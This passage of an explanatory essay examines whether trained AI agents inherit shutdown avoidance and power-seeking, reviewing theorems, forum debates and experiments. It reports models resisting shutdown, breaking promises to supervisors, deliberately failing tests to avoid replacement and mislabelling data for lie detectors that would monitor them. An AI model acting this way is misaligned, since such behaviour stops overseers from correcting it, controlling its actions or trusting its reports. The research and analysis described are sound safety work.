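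A cautious agent can deal with such ignorance by assuming the worst possible continuation. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the worst continuation is zero forever, which gives the same result as death. If they range from −1 to 0, the worst is −1 forever, so the agent avoids exactly the actions that Martin and colleagues' agent would seek. In the two-action example, the lowest possible reward is 1, so the agent assumes it will receive at least 1 per step whatever happens. The original risky action, which pays 2, is then worth 4/3 instead of 2/3, so the agent takes it.

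## Third point of dispute: whether trained agents inherit the tendency

The theorems describe agents that already have a goal and pursue it well. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting a neural network until its behaviour earns a high reward, without directly giving it a goal, and then use it in situations that training never covered. Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones, and Turner and Tadepalli point out that a trained agent need not be even approximately optimal for its reward. Someone who accepts every theorem therefore still needs an argument that training produces the kind of agents the theorems describe.

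### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer such an argument. They assume that training gives an agent a goal, expressed as a reward function, which may differ from the one its designers used. The "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent trains on levels where the coin is always at the far end. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignores it and runs to the end.

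Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state, where one action leads to shutdown and the others lead to states it never visited in training. Suppose a robot learned to deliver parcels in one building and now starts work in a second, where it can enter Off or settle in one of three rooms. Its training doesn't constrain the rewards in the second building, so swapping two of them turns one goal compatible with that training into another. The counting argument for retargetable agents then applies, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, where n is the number of states the agent can reach and then revisit often enough for the swap to work.

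The result needs six assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal.
- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible set, with equal chances.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high enough.
- The agent cannot get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.

The ban on negative rewards has a large effect because in this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, not at every step. Suppose all rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, each room is one step away, and γ is 0.9. Settling in a room is then worth ten times that room's reward. Shutdown is best only if its reward is more than ten times the best room's, which happens for 0.025 per cent of reward functions with three rooms and 5 per cent with one. If the agent collected the shutdown reward at every step, the figures would be 25 and 50 per cent. The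 agent would therefore nearly always avoid shutdown even if survival led to a single room, so in this model the number of rooms matters much less than whether the agent collects the shutdown reward once or at every step.

The swap also has to leave the agent's training behaviour optimal. Krakovna and Kramar rule out a path from the new states back to the old ones, but a path from the old states to the new ones matters too. Suppose the robot could have walked to the second building during training and never did. Its goal gives 0.5 per step in the first building, 1 for a single visit to Off, and nothing in the three rooms, so a farsighted robot should stay where it is. After a swap, one room gives 1 per step, so the robot should have left, and the swapped goal no longer fits its training. The argument holds only if the robot could not have reached the second building earlier.

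The assumption of equal chances is the hardest to defend. CoinRun shows that an agent can learn an unintended goal, but it also suggests that training favours some goals over others, since the agent chose the end of the level over the coin. Thorstad objects that shuffled rewards have no influence on an actual agent, and the same objection applies to goals that training could have produced but didn't. Networks also carry features from old situations to new ones. If the robot learned in the first building to stop whenever its operator asked, the goal "be off when the operator asks" fits its training and also applies in the second building. Shuffling only the second building's rewards breaks that link. A robot could equally have learned to stay near parcels, which would carry over as a reason to keep running. The counting argument cannot settle which of these a network learns.

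### What reward does to a network

Krakovna and Kramar take one of their doubts from Turner, who argued in a 2022 post, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that reward shapes a network without becoming its goal. The training algorithm uses reward to strengthen some of the network's tendencies over others. The trained network may have a habit of running to the right, or a goal of reaching coins, and it need not represent reward at all. If so, the reward function in the theorems describes the training process rather than the agent's goal.

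Turner had earlier defended the study of optimal policies in a forum exchange with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Ngo asked how an agent comes to have a goal. He argued that a very intelligent planner trained on a random reward function would probably develop the usual instrumental aims, but that a randomly initialised network trained on the same reward would probably get stuck early and never form the concept of a goal. He also argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would require infinite computation, and that studying one, like studying a complete cheat sheet, teaches us little about skill.

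Turner compared the theory to a physicist's spherical cow, a simple model that can be made more realistic later. He also argued that an agent doesn't have to be optimal to see the problem with shutdown. For most randomly drawn goals, even a person can think of a better plan than being switched off, so a capable agent should be able to as well. Ngo replied that the goals networks learn may look nothing like randomly drawn reward functions. Training might be good at producing agents that follow rules but bad at producing agents that plan, and the rule-following agents could do well on almost any reward without acquiring instrumental aims.

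Turner later added a note to the exchange conceding that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that failing to listen had made Turner's work much less useful. But Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about a network that plans internally, with a utility function defined over its own concepts. Applying them this way means counting the outcomes that the network distinguishes and shuffling the utility functions that training might have left inside it. Both are much harder to observe than the states and rewards of an MDP.

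Although Ngo objected to the model, he did not reject the worry behind it. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann argue that networks with broad, misaligned goals would tend to seek power. They add that such a network would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and that the high reward it earned would reinforce its misaligned goals. Their argument assumes that the network plans, but it does not depend on a claim about most reward functions.

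### A reward for getting ready to stop

Shutdown avoidance can also arise from a single badly learned reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study the effects of rewarding an agent for a useful step as if that step were the goal. Their example has three states in a row. The first gives 0 per step and is slow to leave. The second is an unpleasant preparatory step that gives −1, and the agent can stay there. The third is the real goal, which gives a large reward and then sends the agent back to the start.

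Suppose the goal gives a reward of 20, and each attempt to leave the first state succeeds with probability 1 in 100. The best policy keeps going round the cycle and earns about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the agent learns its reward from people who approve of progress, so that the preparatory step appears to give 1 instead of −1. By the learned reward, going round the cycle earns about 0.21 per step, while staying at the preparatory step earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

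Even a slight confusion of reward with value can trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues model the learned reward as a mixture of the true reward and each state's value, which includes the reward that people expect later. With the numbers above, a weight of just over 6 per cent on value traps the agent. They prove that any fixed weight, however small, has the same effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the first state slow enough to leave. They also prove that a standard method of learning rewards from human comparisons can learn value instead of reward if people compare single steps and judge each by where it leads. In an Atari experiment they cite, an agent with a learned reward stopped at the top of a ladder in Montezuma's Revenge and stayed there, because the ladder was on the way to a key.

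Marklund and colleagues then apply the idea to shutdown, without proving a theorem about it. If people want a machine to shut down, steps towards shutdown are useful, and a learned reward function may reward them. If shutting down gives 10 once and each step of preparation gives 0.5, a farsighted machine goes on preparing and never shuts down. The machine stays on because it values preparation, although they describe it as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. The result depends on shutdown being rewarded only once. If the reward of 10 continued at every step after shutdown, the machine would shut down as soon as it could.

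This mechanism predicts a different pattern from the terminal-state theorems. An agent affected by it would stay on even if surviving did not let it reach any new states, and correcting the reward for one state would remove the problem.

### Four explanations for the same behaviour

If a language model avoids shutdown in an experiment, it may have worked out that staying on serves its goal, the case the theorems cover. It may instead be imitating human text, in which characters often try to avoid death. It may be following an instruction to finish a task. Or training may have given it a habit, such as persisting until the work is complete, that it applies without weighing the consequences.

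Imitation is a more plausible explanation when a model protects something other than itself. Fortune (2026) described University of California research on models that act to keep other models running. One suggested explanation was that the models reproduce a human instinct to protect loved ones, or even strangers. Under the terminal-state theorems, an agent has no reason to save another agent unless the other agent is useful to it.

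To tell the explanations apart, an experiment has to change the factor behind one of them and hold the others fixed. The studies below differ widely in how far they do this.

### Does reinforcement learning make models seek reward?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested Turner's point about reward, but not shutdown itself. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined whether reinforcement learning makes a model act on its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They used four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training.

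A model that wants to help its users and a model that wants to please its grader usually do the same thing. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. If both copies write code the way the grader in their documents prefers, the model is seeking reward in this sense. The researchers ran this test for three coding-style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law, which took 36 trained models per checkpoint.

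The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Results for pairings that left out the grader changed comparatively little. The tendency clearly grew on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The figures come from about 300 runs per condition.

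| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A fixed habit of finishing tasks would not reverse when the model's beliefs changed, so habit alone cannot explain the late checkpoint's behaviour. Simple imitation is also an unlikely explanation, because the documents described what graders and leaders want but never showed a model obeying them. The design also distinguishes pleasing the grader from serving users or developers. Turner argued that a network need not come to represent reward, but in this run the network did to a considerable degree.

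Evidence that a model wants its grader's approval does not establish that it would try to preserve itself. Such a model might stay on to earn more approval, or shut down promptly because it expects the grader to approve of that. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid modification, and only the second would be protecting itself. Their evidence on o3 also comes from a single training run.

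### One model family through training

If reinforcement learning gives models instrumental aims, those aims should become more common as training continues. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* follows OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model, through 16 checkpoints. The last stages of training use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to problems, such as maths problems, and rewards correct ones.

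At each checkpoint, the researchers gave the model the same 76 written scenarios in six categories, including evading shutdown, deception and self-copying. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed instrumental behaviour.

| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning on examples | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
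| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| End of RLVR | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate had already risen before RLVR began, and it ended lower than it started. Between the first and last rows, the model stopped giving instrumental responses in 13 scenarios and started giving them in 3. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The rate for a larger model from the same family fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent between the same two stages.

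The peak is less certain than the final decline. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of responses at step 200, against 88 per cent at the end. The researchers also limited responses to 1,024 tokens (word fragments). If later checkpoints reason for longer before they answer, the judge may have seen less of what they would have proposed.

This decline does not contradict the terminal-state theorems, because RLVR on maths and code hardly resembles their setting. A correct answer earns its reward once, much like Russell's single cup of coffee, and the model gains nothing from surviving afterwards. But the decline is evidence against the simpler belief that any optimisation for reward makes a model more inclined to preserve itself.

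The scenarios cannot distinguish the four explanations. They require a written plan, and some come close to inviting a devious one, with wording such as whether the model would consider "indirect or subtle approaches". A high score could reflect reasoning from the assigned goal, a story like those the model has read, or an attempt to give the answer the user seems to want. The researchers found that harmful-sounding wording did not explain the trend, but that finding does not show where the behaviour comes from. A low score at the end may mean that the model has stopped reasoning this way, or only that it has stopped writing such reasoning down.

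### Shutdown tests and ambiguous instructions

In the best-known shutdown experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent.

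In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda looked for the cause. They rebuilt the environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several instructions. Their standard was stricter than Palisade's because they counted any response other than immediately triggering the shutdown as non-compliance, even an attempt to hand in the answers early.

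| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance warning of shutdown | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but comply if a shutdown message comes | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after handing in the answers | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The true rate is probably below 0.3 per cent where there were no cases in 1,000 runs, and below 0.6 per cent where there were none in 500. These limits apply only to this environment, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their wording would work elsewhere.

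The fourth row is strong evidence against a drive to survive no matter what, because a threat of deletion had no effect. The last row matches LeCun's remark that a coffee robot has no reason to resist shutdown once the coffee has arrived. Together, the two rows suggest that the models resisted shutdown because it interrupted their work.

It is less clear that "ambiguous instructions" is an alternative to the instrumental explanation. In the comments on the post, one critic argued that a model which resists shutdown to finish its assigned task is reasoning exactly as instrumental convergence predicts, and that clear instructions stop it by giving it a different goal. Another commenter replied by distinguishing narrow instrumental behaviour, which serves the task in the prompt, from a general tendency that training instils and that appears whatever the prompt. The experiment gives evidence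 only of the narrow kind, which is much easier to manage if developers can reliably put "allow shutdown" at the top of a model's goals. The critic doubted that they could do the same for every unwanted method a model might discover.

Gemini may also have treated the shutdown message as part of the puzzle. Its output raised this possibility in a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number with one. A model that treats the message this way may disable the shutdown because puzzles reward getting past obstacles. The tests therefore separate survival as an end from survival for the sake of a task, but they do not separate reasoning about the task from a learned habit of getting round obstacles.

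*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied how useful the forbidden behaviour was. It used seven office-like computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a forbidden shortcut. Some shortcuts interfered with shutdown controls, and others took resources or broke different rules. Ten models attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

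The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those runs. When the shortcut, but not the approved procedure, could complete the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling models that success was critical, or describing the situation as a threat to their existence, had no comparable effect.

If the models were imitating fictional machines, they should have responded to the threat. Instead, they responded to whether the shortcut was necessary, as an agent that reasons from its task would. But a habit of completing tasks by any remaining route would produce the same pattern. The shortcuts were also so varied that the overall rate does not measure self-preservation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues themselves use "instrumental" to describe the action, not its cause.

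### Whom the agent protects

*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of self-preservation in agents that use tools, gives the clearest evidence that a model's own fate can affect its behaviour. The researchers wrote 142 scenarios in which a simulated person hands an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion, give up access to a system or report its own fault. They tested 15 models in 6,944 episodes. A language model judged the agent's behaviour, and fixed rules checked the record of its actions.

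Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of episodes, ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The definition is broad, because it includes agents that protest and then comply. But in 70 per cent of the cases, the step the person needed never happened. The rate was highest, at 69 per cent, when agents had to give up access or computing power, and near the middle when they were asked to accept shutdown.

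In 12 scenarios, the researchers also weakened one source of pressure at a time. Replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode in which the agent kept its data had the strongest effect. It halved the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome, from 24 to 12 per cent. An agent that cares about its future options should respond this way, because it can recover from a restriction but not from deletion. But a model that imitates people would also respond this way, because "deletion" is a more frightening word.

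The reasons agents gave changed independently of each other. When agents faced restriction instead of deletion, they mentioned their own fate in 3 per cent of episodes, down from 10 per cent, but still mentioned the task in 12 per cent. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved mentions of the task and left mentions of the agent's own fate unchanged. Two different motives, or at least two different patterns of response, seem to produce the same behaviour.

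Matched pairs of scenarios test this without relying on what the agents say. The two scenarios in each pair present the same decision but differ in who or what bears the loss.

| Behaviour | When more is at stake | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabels data that will train a lie detector | 21% when the detector will monitor the agent itself | 7% when it will monitor another agent or a human employee |
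| Deliberately fails a test | 24% when a high score leads to its replacement and deletion | 5% when the score has no such consequence |
| Resists uninstalling itself and deleting its memory | 54% when the memory holds a clinic's only copy of some notes | 10% when it does not |
| Resists a cost cut | 51% when the cut removes the agent | 64% when it removes an ordinary tool |

A general habit of finishing work cannot explain the first two rows, because the work is the same in both columns, and following instructions cannot easily explain them either. Some models do act differently when the consequences fall on them. The last two rows show that much apparent self-preservation protects something other than the model itself, and that an overall rate mixes these cases.

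The pairs do not rule out imitation. People also distort evidence about themselves more readily than evidence about others, so a model that plays a human-like character would produce the results in the first two rows without working out that survival serves a goal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that at least one model's behaviour may reflect how it interprets its role. They found that telling agents they were in an evaluation lowered self-preservation only from 68 to 60 per cent. Awareness of the test is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but the result provides little evidence about role-play.

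One result fits the theorems poorly. In the original 12 scenarios, the agent had to carry out the unwelcome step itself, and it blocked the outcome in 82 per cent of self-preservation cases, often by agreeing and then doing nothing. When the step was already scheduled and the agent had to intervene to stop it, it blocked the outcome in fewer than half of the cases. The number of endings is the same in both setups, provided that intervening is easy and carries no penalty. People often judge harm through inaction less severely than harm through action, and the agents' behaviour resembles this pattern. Some of the inaction may also be incompetence, since weaker models sometimes ended the conversation too early.

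### A direct test of the terminal-state prediction

None of these experiments varies the number of endings an agent can still reach by surviving, which is what the terminal-state theorems depend on. Experimenters could test this directly by training many small agents on different reward functions, then placing each in a new building with an Off state and n rooms where it can settle. They would vary n and keep everything else the same, including the distance to Off and to each room.

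Off should pay at every step and rewards should be positive as often as negative, because under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions the agents would nearly always avoid shutdown whatever the value of n. If training leaves the agents with goals that treat the new states like independent draws, the share that avoids shutdown should follow the count:

| Rooms | Off states that the agent can choose between | Predicted share that avoids shutdown |
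|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |

With 200 separately trained agents in each condition, the difference between 75 and 91 per cent would be about four standard errors. The last row matters most because it keeps the ten rooms but removes the advantage of survival by adding more ways to be off. An agent would avoid Off equally often in every row if it had a fixed habit of doing so, or if it had learned a single value for "being off" and found the rooms about equally attractive.

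The open question is how agents value terminal states that their training never scored. Giving the agents a list of scores for the new states would not answer it, because a competent agent would pick the state with the highest score, and the predicted shares would follow from arithmetic.

Experiments on language models need one more control, because the training text includes writing about machines that fear being switched off. Experimenters could describe Off as a storage room and one of the rooms as a shutdown, while leaving the possible moves unchanged. The model's choices should change with the labels if it is imitating human text, but stay the same if it is reasoning about its options. A similar test could use Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, keeping the description of deletion word for word the same and changing only the number of different projects open to the agent afterwards.
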